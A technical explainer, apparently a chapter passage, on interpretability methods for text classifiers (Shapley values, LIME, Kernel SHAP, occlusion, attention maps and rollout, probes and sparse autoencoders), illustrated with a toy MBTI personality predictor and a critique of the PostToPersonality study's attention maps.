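The score is 2/3 + 2/6 = 1. "Alone" also scores 1 by symmetry, and "party" scores −1 because it lowers the logit by 1 whenever it is added. These scores match those from integrated gradients and add up to the true change of 1. For the user who writes "INTJ" ten times, only the first mention added raises the logit, and each mention is first in a tenth of the orders, so each scores 0.2 and is shaded pale but not white.

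Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values for machine-learning models. Their main argument for it is a theorem showing that, among methods that express a prediction as a constant plus one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores and the constant add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

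They also asked people to divide a profit among three men, who together earned $1 for each question the best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so the profit was $5. The Shapley shares are $3, $2 and nothing, whereas occlusion would give the first man $1 and the others nothing. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods, which is some evidence that Shapley values divide credit in a way people find fair. A harder problem remains, because the formula needs the predictor's output for every partial text. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the result is only as good as the definition of removal used to produce those outputs.

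### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the predictor near one text with a simple formula. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure. A program makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and runs the predictor on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula usually keeps only a few words so that the explanation stays short, and the coefficient for each word's presence is that word's score.

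The LIME paper's best-known example resembles label leakage. A classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

For the toy post, a program can use all eight combinations of words instead of a random sample. With equal weights, the best linear fit is

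0.5 + a + b − c

The word scores of 1, 1 and −1 equal the Shapley values. But the formula gives the full post a logit of 1.5 instead of the true value of 1, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the cap and least squares spreads the error across the points it fits. The results change with the weights, as the table shows.

| Weights on the eight texts | Constant | "INTJ" | "alone" | "party" | Fitted logit of the full post |
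|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Halved for each missing word | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1 | 1.22 |
| Zero if more than one word is missing | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If LIME counts only the texts nearest the original, it reduces to occlusion, and the leaked label disappears from the heatmap again. The width of the neighbourhood can therefore determine whether a reader sees the leak.

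Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's version of the same regression, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of n words has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full one, which forces the formula to match the predictor exactly at both. In practice a program builds in these two conditions directly or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, uses a very large number such as a million. In between, nearly full and nearly empty texts count most. With ten words, a text that keeps one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a text that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives little weight to nearly empty texts, but they are where a redundant cue shows what it can do by itself.

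In the three-word example, Kernel SHAP differs from the equal-weights fit only in the constant. The two differ much more on the ten mentions of "INTJ". Kernel SHAP gives each mention a score of 0.2, while equal weights on all 1,024 combinations give each about 0.004, because a mention matters only when the other nine are missing, which is rare.

LIME usually represents a text by recording only whether each word occurs, so removing "INTJ" removes all ten mentions at once and the word gets the full 2 points. But every occurrence of a word then has the same colour, whatever its context. Removing every "INTJ" would also fail to show the word's influence if the user also writes "introvert" and "alone", which can support the same prediction.

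### The cost on long texts

The exact Shapley calculation doubles in size with every added word. Thirty words have about a billion combinations, so a program has to sample them on real posts. A common default for Kernel SHAP is 2,048 runs plus twice the number of words. The table applies this default to the setup of Saeteros and colleagues, which has four models and about five 256-word fragments for the average Kaggle user. For LIME, the table uses 5,000 samples, as in an example reported by Ribeiro and colleagues.

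| Method | Runs per fragment and model | Runs per user, all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 257 | about 4,900 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2,560 | about 51,000 |
| LIME | 5,000 | 100,000 |

Poché and colleagues say that attributions typically need 10 to 100 runs of the model. That is realistic for a sentence, but removing each word of a 256-word fragment in turn takes 256 runs.

Sampling also makes the scores vary, so running LIME twice on the same text can highlight different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random samples as one source of uncertainty in its explanations. Fitting a regression is also not always a good use of the model runs. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave each method the same number of model runs, usually 1,000 per text. Trying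 random sets of words did better than LIME in nine of ten comparisons at finding a small set that kept the model confident of its prediction.

### Texts with holes

The main objection to removal methods is that texts with missing words are unlike the predictor's training data, so its output on such a text may be weak evidence of how it processed the full text.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how the choice of replacement token can affect the result. A model rated the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token reduced this to 0.890, a fall of about 1.75 in the logit, which would make the comma a major reason for the prediction. But replacing it with the word "a" gave 0.977, so the model was evidently reacting to the padding and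 not to the loss of the comma.

A model can also stay confident when too little of its input remains to justify its answer. Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", and their reading-comprehension model gave the same answer while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 81 on full questions and 32 on questions reduced this way.

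Hase and colleagues think the objection to replacing words needs a better argument than it usually gets. For one particular trained model, they say, replacing the words is undoubtedly what lowered its confidence. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on things nobody wants an explanation to describe. Suppose researchers train BERT to judge single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, which never appeared in that training, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Every word's score is a difference from that output, so the heatmap would partly reflect those weights and settings, while people expect it to show what the model learned from its data.

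The objection is more serious for Kernel SHAP than for occlusion. One gap in 256 words is a small disturbance, whereas Kernel SHAP relies heavily on nearly empty texts and uses the completely empty text as its baseline. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found that ordinarily trained classifiers did worse on fully masked texts than a program that always guesses the most common class. So the texts that best reveal redundant cues are also the ones on which the predictor's output is least trustworthy.

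The choice of filler matters too. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how well ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models kept their accuracy. Using mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the removed positions both worked well. With BERT on film reviews, setting the embeddings to zero was up to 10 points worse than using mask tokens. A baseline of zeros is therefore not a safe choice for occlusion, although it suited integrated gradients in the study of agency.

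### Plausible substitutes

A program can replace a removed word with one that fits the context instead of leaving a gap. Kim and colleagues use BERT to suggest replacements, run the predictor with each, and average the results, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each word. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so they skip the very unlikely ones. With this method, words that human raters had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when padding filled the gap.

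Hase and colleagues found that the same idea regularly preserved accuracy more than 10 points worse than the best filler. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues compared their method with padding and unknown tokens but not with the mask token, which did well in the later study. Accuracy is also an imperfect test of substitutes, because a fluent substitute can change the meaning. In the sentence about great fun, replacing the comma with "not", which also fits there, reduced the probability to 0.457.

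*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) applies the idea to models that generate text. It replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words suggested by RoBERTa and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. If the probability falls, the replaced tokens' importance scores rise and the others' fall. ReAGent repeats this until it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still find the original answer among the model's top three. On six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, it was more faithful than seven other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients.

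ReAGent has two drawbacks for personality heatmaps. Its final scores are all positive and add up to 1, so it could not show "party" as evidence against introversion. It also still handles heavy redundancy poorly. If a text mentions "INTJ" ten times and each token has a 30% chance of replacement, all ten mentions disappear together about six times in a million.

Using substitutes also changes what a score means, because the score then compares a word with its likely alternatives instead of with its absence. Kim and colleagues found that "bit" in "a bit disappointing" counted against a negative rating, since a more likely alternative such as "very" would have been harsher. On a personality forum, this could hide a leaked type label. In "INTJ here", a model that knows the forum might suggest "INFJ" or "INTP". Both are introverted types, so a prediction of introversion would hardly change, and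 the label would get a low score even though it reveals the answer.

### Removing sentences and posts

Larger units leave fewer combinations to sample, and a text with one sentence removed still reads naturally. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran Kernel SHAP on whole sentences in film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They repeated each explanation ten times and compared the top quarter of the units. The overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Part of this difference arises because a review has few sentences, so the same ones are more likely to rank at the top again by chance. They also replaced the removed sentences with unknown tokens instead of deleting them, which made the texts less natural.

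People then labelled texts with the top 10% highlighted. On film reviews, an easy task, accuracy fell from 0.87 with no highlights to 0.84 with highlighted sentences and 0.80 with highlighted words. On the harder task of spotting promotional Wikipedia articles, the corresponding figures were 0.62, 0.65 and 0.61, but the differences were not statistically significant.

For the Kaggle data, the whole post is an even better unit to remove, because a user with 49 posts is as ordinary as one with 50. Occluding each post in turn takes 51 runs if the predictor can read all the posts at once. However, larger units give less detail. The toy post is a single sentence, so its sentence score would be 1, which wouldn't show that a leaked label was responsible. A sensible compromise is to find the important posts first and then remove words within them.

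### Predictors trained on masked text

Another solution is to include texts with missing words in the fine-tuning data. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of each batch of texts intact and the other half masked at random, at rates from 0 to 100%. This caused no loss of accuracy on their 16 datasets, though training took roughly twice as long. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each text plus a copy with half or more of its tokens removed. This lowered the models' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but raised their accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

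Occlusion becomes one of the best methods with a predictor of this kind. Madsen and colleagues measured how much faster accuracy fell when they masked the highest-scoring words rather than random ones. On film reviews, occlusion scored 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8 and input times gradient −3.7, which is worse than random. On a reasoning task, occlusion and integrated gradients tied at about 40. The test probably favours occlusion because it also masks words.

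Masked training suits personality classifiers because researchers usually fine-tune these themselves. Given a fully masked text, a classifier trained this way should predict roughly the class shares in the data, such as 86% intuitive, which would give Kernel SHAP a meaningful starting point. But masked training produces a new predictor, so it can't be used to explain one already in use. It also doesn't fix redundancy. Even a predictor that handles gaps perfectly would give "INTJ" an occlusion score of 0 in the toy post.

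### Explaining a model through an API

Companies often offer their models only through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns a response. If the API also returns probabilities, all the removal methods above can still be used. The logit is again the logarithm of the odds between "introvert" and "extravert", and the program removes parts of the posts but not of the question. Most such models have no mask token, but Madsen and colleagues mention a workaround in which the prompt tells the model that some content may be redacted and a word such as "redacted" marks each gap.

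Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) compare the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token could be anything, in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. They weight the alternative tokens by the model's own probabilities, so they don't need a second model to suggest words. The method does need probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which they note are easy to get from a model on one's own computer but not through a chatbot or a company's API.

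If the API returns only answers, occlusion is nearly useless, because removing one word rarely changes the answer. In the toy post it never does, so all three words score 0. LIME can still work, since its regression accepts yes-or-no results. Count a text as 1 if the logit is above 0 and as 0 otherwise, and the equal-weights fit over the eight texts is

0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

This finds the leaked label but misses "party", which lowers the logit without changing the answer. If the model's answers vary, repeating the request gives an estimate of the probability. A hundred requests per text bring the standard error down to 0.05 or less. With that many requests per text, removing whole posts is about the only practical choice, and it takes about 5,100 requests for a user with 50 posts.

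## Attention maps

An attention map colours each token by its attention weight, which a transformer already computes to make its prediction, so the map takes very little extra computation. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Attention took 0.31 seconds per review, integrated gradients 6.45 seconds, and a removal method called Value Zeroing 45.2 seconds. However, a token's attention weight does not measure its importance.

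### Where the weights come from

In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. To update one position, it compares that position's query q with the key k_i of each token i, and turns the results into weights:

s_i = q·k_i / √d

w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Here d is the length of the query and n is the number of tokens. The weights are always positive and add up to 1. With only two tokens and values of 2.2 and 0 for s, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The model then mixes the tokens' values in these proportions:

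output = w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, and every head has a weight for every pair of tokens. A fragment of 256 tokens therefore produces more than nine million weights, but a heatmap needs only 256, one per token. With a BERT classifier, researchers often average the heads in the last layer and use the weights at the opening marker, from which the classifier computes its logit. With a prompted model, the equivalent is the last position before the answer.

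The choice of layer can change the map substantially. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. They compared the attention weights with occlusion scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

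### Weight is not contribution

Suppose that in the last layer of some predictor, "here" has a weight of 0.9 and "INTJ" a weight of 0.1. The value vector of "here" would raise the logit for Introversion by 0.1 if the model used it at full strength, and that of "INTJ" would raise it by 5. The contributions are

"here": 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

"INTJ": 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The leaked label "INTJ" contributes more than five times as much as "here", but the attention map shades "here" nine times as strongly, so a reader would probably overlook the label.

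The weights also have no sign. If the value of "party" lowered the logit by 5, a weight of 0.1 would subtract 0.5 from it, but "party" would have the same colour as "INTJ". *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that also accounts for the size of the value vector. The correction would help with "here" and "INTJ" but not with "party", because a size is never negative. Other methods, including one by Huang and Chan, combine attention with gradients.

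An attention map also cannot be blank, because the attention weights always add up to 1. Even if a BERT classifier learned to answer "N" for every text, the map would highlight some words.

### Attention rollout

A high weight on "party" in the last layer may reflect the influence of "alone", since earlier layers have mixed the two. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens. Each layer adds the output of attention to whatever was already at the position, and rollout assumes that half comes from each source. If W is a layer's table of weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which links every position only to itself, then

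A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

where L is the number of layers. Take a model with two layers. In the first, the position of "party" gives all its attention to "alone", and the opening marker gives all its attention to itself. In the second, the marker gives all its attention to "party". A map of the last layer would colour only "party". Rollout gives "party" 0.25 and "alone" 0.25, and leaves 0.5 on the marker.

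Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow between each word and the marker. On the verb task, both methods agreed with occlusion much better than the raw weights did in the later layers:

| Rank correlation with occlusion | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
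| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The improvement almost vanished on film reviews. With DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the correlations with gradients in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. A verb's number usually depends on one noun, but the evidence in a review is spread over many words, as it is in personality prediction. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) also tested rollout on DistilBERT and film reviews. Rollout often highlighted the opening marker, punctuation and common function words, while integrated gradients picked out words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla judged the maps by eye, so the comparison is mainly about plausibility.

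Rollout leaves out the value vectors, so it is no better than raw attention at separating large contributions from small ones. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, point out that it also leaves out the small networks between the attention steps. They studied transformers that predict people's age from metabolic measurements, and found that the rows of the rollout table, each of which is the map for one position, became more alike with depth. When the rows are nearly the same, the map for the marker is close to the map for any other position, so it reveals little about the prediction in particular. They use rollout to study how attention spreads through a network, and say explicitly that they don't use it as a faithful attribution.

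In a chatbot, each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will therefore both favour the start of the text unless the analyst corrects for this.

### Is attention an explanation?

Most of the evidence in the best-known dispute about attention comes from BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the results. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

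They found little agreement between attention weights and either gradients or occlusion. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with occlusion. On distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, every average was below 0.15. But when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer, and a transformer does this many times.

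Changing the attention weights often barely affected the prediction either. In one negative review, the model gave a lot of attention to "waste", but shuffling the weights among the words typically changed the output by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same, and found a set that favoured "was" instead. A heatmap of these weights would suggest a different reason for the same answer. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling the weights for positive cases changed the output a lot, probably because a few words almost settle the diagnosis. A type name on a personality forum could have a similar effect.

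Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that a weight indicates how much the model relies on the numbers at that position, whichever words those numbers came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the decision changed. Zeroing the weight of the highest-weighted sentence usually had more effect than zeroing that of a random sentence. But in at least 84% of the texts in each of four datasets, neither change altered the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to support the answer. The same redundancy makes occlusion fail in the toy post.

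They then erased items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

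Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They argue that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand for each text produces something that no training would have produced. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to one number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding a second explanation also doesn't prove the first one false.

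Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention weights could not move as far from the originals as in the earlier experiment. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905 (F1 combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect), against 0.902 for the original. They then tested whether each model's attention weights highlighted useful words by using the weights in a simple network that processes each word separately.

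| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly not arbitrary, since they were far more useful than the alternatives on three of the four tasks. This shows that the attended words are informative about the class, but not that they caused a particular prediction. The alternative models are still a problem for anyone who wants a faithful heatmap, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge. They also remark that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", because fixing all the weights to be equal barely hurt the original type of model on some tasks.

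Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone would use attention to find which input words mattered for a prediction, when gradient, propagation and removal methods address that aim directly. Most of these methods follow the whole calculation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, so convenience is a weak reason to use attention instead. This argument seems right for personality heatmaps, at least when the researcher has the model's weights, which are also needed to extract attention.

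Some researchers still defend attention as one explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes this position about a classifier of legal cases, but also removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the predictions change. With a check like this, attention picks out candidate sentences with little computation, and the removal test provides evidence of whether they affect the prediction.

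### Attention in larger models

Recent results are kinder to attention than the older dispute would suggest. Huang and Chan tested the last layer's raw weights on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, they kept each token with a probability that depended on its score, blanked out the others, and measured how well the model's output survived. They kept the same expected share of tokens for every method. Higher is better:

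| Method | Film reviews, 8B | Yes-or-no questions, 8B | Average of five tasks, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.551 | 0.291 | 0.510 |
| Gradient | 0.568 | 0.384 | 0.603 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.585 | 0.357 | 0.601 |
| Raw attention | 0.603 | 0.337 | 0.619 |

Attention scored highest of any method on the film reviews, though only slightly above random scores, and had the best average on the larger model. It did less well on questions about a passage. When Huang and Chan instead removed the high-scoring tokens from those passages, the 8B model's output changed less with attention scores than with random ones (1.57 against 1.89).

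They also repeated the tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that blanking out a token removed its content without shifting the model's attention to other tokens. Several methods then did better than attention on average. Huang and Chan conclude that some words receive attention but have little effect on the output, as "here" does in the example above.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. An attention map would therefore look almost the same whether or not the instruction worked. Similarly, a map for a personality predictor might highlight "introvert" in "I'm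 not an introvert" without showing whether the model had taken the "not" into account.

### PostToPersonality

*From Post To Personality* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention maps to interpret PostToPersonality, a system that predicts MBTI types on the Kaggle data. The system uses two language models. The first, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that the researchers fine-tuned and ran locally, writes a short psychological assessment from a user's posts. The system then searches the training data for the five users whose posts and assessments are most similar. It sends the new user's posts and assessment, along with the five similar users' posts and types, to DeepSeek-V3, which runs online and predicts the four-letter type.

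Ma and colleagues present maps for two users. The system correctly classified the first as ENTP, and the map gives "controversy" 0.94, "thought" 0.84, "problem" 0.81 and "think" 0.54. Ma and colleagues connect these words with the ENTP's reputation as a debater who enjoys ideas, and credit the model with a "nuanced understanding of personality features". The second user is an INTJ whom the system classified as INFP. In the second map, "Art" has 1.00 and "painting" 0.95, while "strategy" has 0.32 and "system" 0.28. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model relied on a stereotype of the artistic INFP and missed the systematic thinking typical of an INTJ.

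Both maps come from the last layer of the local model, which doesn't make the prediction. It affects the result only through its assessment and its part in the search for similar users. The accuracy of different versions of the system gives some idea of how much each part matters:

| Version | I/E | N/S | T/F | J/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.931 | 0.886 |
| Without the similar users | 0.829 | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.829 |
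| Local model not fine-tuned | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.867 |
| MindChat as the local model | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM as the local model | 0.896 | 0.867 | 0.938 | 0.840 |

Leaving out the similar users lowers the scores by 6 to 10 percentage points. Replacing the local model with MindChat, which would have its own attention maps, changes no score by more than 3 points, although replacing it with ChatGLM lowers the N/S score by 8. When Ma and colleagues tested the 8B DeepSeek model alone as a baseline, it was right about N/S only 42% of the time, whereas always answering "N" would be right 86% of the time. The system's AUC doesn't measure the online model's confidence, because Ma and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the similar users' types.

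The numbers on the maps are also hard to interpret. The four weights quoted for the ENTP add up to 3.13, so they can't be ordinary attention weights from one position, which would add up to at most 1. Ma and colleagues must have rescaled or combined them, but don't explain how they did so or which heads and positions they used. If they set the highest weight to 1, a score of 1.00 for "Art" would mean only that no other word received more attention. Its share of the total attention could be 1% or less in a text of this length.

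The highlights may be partly due to the local model favouring early tokens, as chatbots tend to. The appendix prints both users' posts, and "thought", "problem" and "controversy" appear only in the ENTP's first post. "Art" and "painting" also appear in the INTJ's first post, though they recur later. "Strategy" and "system", whose low weights are supposed to explain the mistake, don't appear anywhere in the INTJ's printed posts. They may come from another part of the model's input, but then they aren't evidence of how this user thinks.

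The posts also contain type names, which are common in this dataset. The ENTP wonders about being an ESTP and decides to "go with EXTP for now". The INTJ mentions a time "before I knew I was an INTJ". Ma and colleagues describe converting the text to lower case, reducing words to their dictionary forms, and removing very common words, special characters and links, but they don't describe any step that would remove "intj". The appendix prints the posts before this cleaning, so it doesn't show exactly what the models read, but the type names probably reached both of them. The similar users' posts probably contain type names too, and the system also supplies those users' actual types. Some of the 93% accuracy on I/E may therefore come from reading labels, and the maps can't rule this out.

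The maps give some evidence about where the local model's attention went, and they suggest experiments, such as replacing "art" and "painting" with "chess" to see whether the online model still answers INFP. But they don't explain why the system got the type wrong in the second case, even though the user had stated it. Perhaps the similar users were mostly INFPs, the most common type in the data. Or perhaps the assessment, which begins with "Emotional intensity", pushed the online model towards Feeling. Running the online model again without the similar users, and then without the assessment, would test both possibilities.

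## Heatmaps of the model's internal features

Attention, gradient and removal maps can all highlight "party" without showing why the word mattered. The predictor may treat it as a sign of sociability, or it may have learned that people who write about political parties tend to be Thinking types. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of LIME and SHAP, which score words but don't explain why a word is predictive.

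A heatmap can colour each token by what the model represents there. A program chooses a pattern in the model's activations, measures how strongly it is present at each token, and shades the text accordingly. A deep shade means that the model represents the pattern at that token, but the model may not use the pattern for its prediction.

### Probes and trait directions

The cheapest way to detect a pattern is a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations. Let h be the activations at one token in one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe is another list w of the same length, plus a constant b:

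score = w·h + b

Geometrically, w is a direction and the score measures how far h extends along it, so a probe for a trait is also called a trait direction. For example, if each token had only two numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8) for introversion and b = 0, then "alone" with h = (2, 1) would score 2.0, and "party" with h = (−1, 0.5) would score −0.2. Once the model has read the text, scoring each extra trait takes only one dot product per token.

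Researchers usually find w by fitting a regression that predicts known trait labels from the activations, or by averaging the activations over texts high in the trait and subtracting the average over texts low in it.

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) used probes to study a language model's impression of a user's warmth and competence, the two dimensions of a psychological theory of stereotypes. They asked three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to write messages from users with given traits, such as a caring but unintelligent user, and collected 274,830 messages per model. They then trained probes to predict the traits from each model's activations as it read its own messages. The best layers gave F1 scores of 75 to 90 out of 100 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence, better than a baseline that only counts words.

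The labels come from the model's stereotypes. For example, Llama portrays a caring but unintelligent user as someone who misspells "computers" and wants help with email. Human annotators mostly agreed with the intended traits, but a probe trained this way detects the kind of person the model associates with a style of writing, which may not match the writer's actual personality. This is an advantage when explaining a prompted personality predictor, because the model's stereotypes may well drive its answer.

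Such a probe is trained with one label per message, so using it to colour single tokens goes beyond what it was trained to do. Attention also mixes information between tokens, so if a post opens with "I'm an introvert", a probe may give high scores to neutral words several sentences later.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a trait that someone has thought of and labelled. To find other patterns, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, the extra network whose units are latents, on the model's activations without labels, then try to name the patterns it finds. The model's neurons, each a single number in the activations, are harder to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more patterns than it has neurons.

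An encoder converts h into a much longer list f of latent activations, and a decoder converts f back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction u_i in the model's activations. The second line therefore amounts to

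ĥ = b_dec + f₁·u₁ + f₂·u₂ + … + f_m·u_m

where m is the number of latents. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most of f at zero. One way to do this is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

where a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Another method, TopK, keeps the K largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Without some such constraint, a large autoencoder could reproduce h in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The intuition behind sparsity, as Peng, Movva and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026), is that a whole dataset may cover a huge number of concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

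To make a heatmap, a program picks one latent and shades each token by that latent's activation, which is never negative.

### A Myers-Briggs latent in Llama

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has a page for a latent that apparently responds to the Myers-Briggs test. It belongs to an autoencoder that the researcher Andy Arditi released for layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The autoencoder has 131,072 latents, and this one is active on 0.013% of tokens.

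If the description is right, a heatmap of the toy post from the earlier sections ("INTJ here, happiest alone, though I went to one party") would colour "INTJ" and leave everything else white. If the tokenizer splits "INTJ" into pieces, the colour might appear only on the last piece, since the model can't identify the code until it has processed all of it. The map contains no information about the model's answer, so it would look the same whether that answer was "introvert" or "extravert".

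Language models wrote the latent's two labels. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the texts that activated the latent most strongly, labeled it "personality tests". OpenAI's o4-mini, given tokens paired with their activations, wrote that it responds to the MBTI and related terms. The labels differ on whether a Big Five questionnaire should activate the latent. Typing one in would show whether it does, and it makes sense to treat any label as a guess until it is tested this way.

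Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that the latent promotes most. They have nothing to do with personality and include "checks" and "GNUC", which score only 0.07. This may be because early latents mostly recognise the input, and later layers determine what the model does with that information. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that almost no latents in the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B promote a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half of those in the final layer do.

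### SAEfarer

Arditi's autoencoder learned from general text, so most of its latents will be irrelevant to any one classification task. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) instead trains its autoencoder on a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier's activations have 768 numbers per token, and the autoencoder has 6,144 latents, only eight of which can be active at a token. Some latents are very specific. One responds to Nintendo consoles, and another to the first number in a sports score.

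Inspecting 6,144 latents by hand would be tedious, so the researchers built SAEfarer, a tool that ranks them using confusion matrices. A confusion matrix counts how often texts of each true class received each predicted class. SAEfarer makes one for every latent, from the articles in which the latent is active on at least one token. A user can, for example, find the latents for which the classifier most often mislabels science articles as business. For each latent, the tool shows extracts with a coloured line under every token to indicate the latent's activation.

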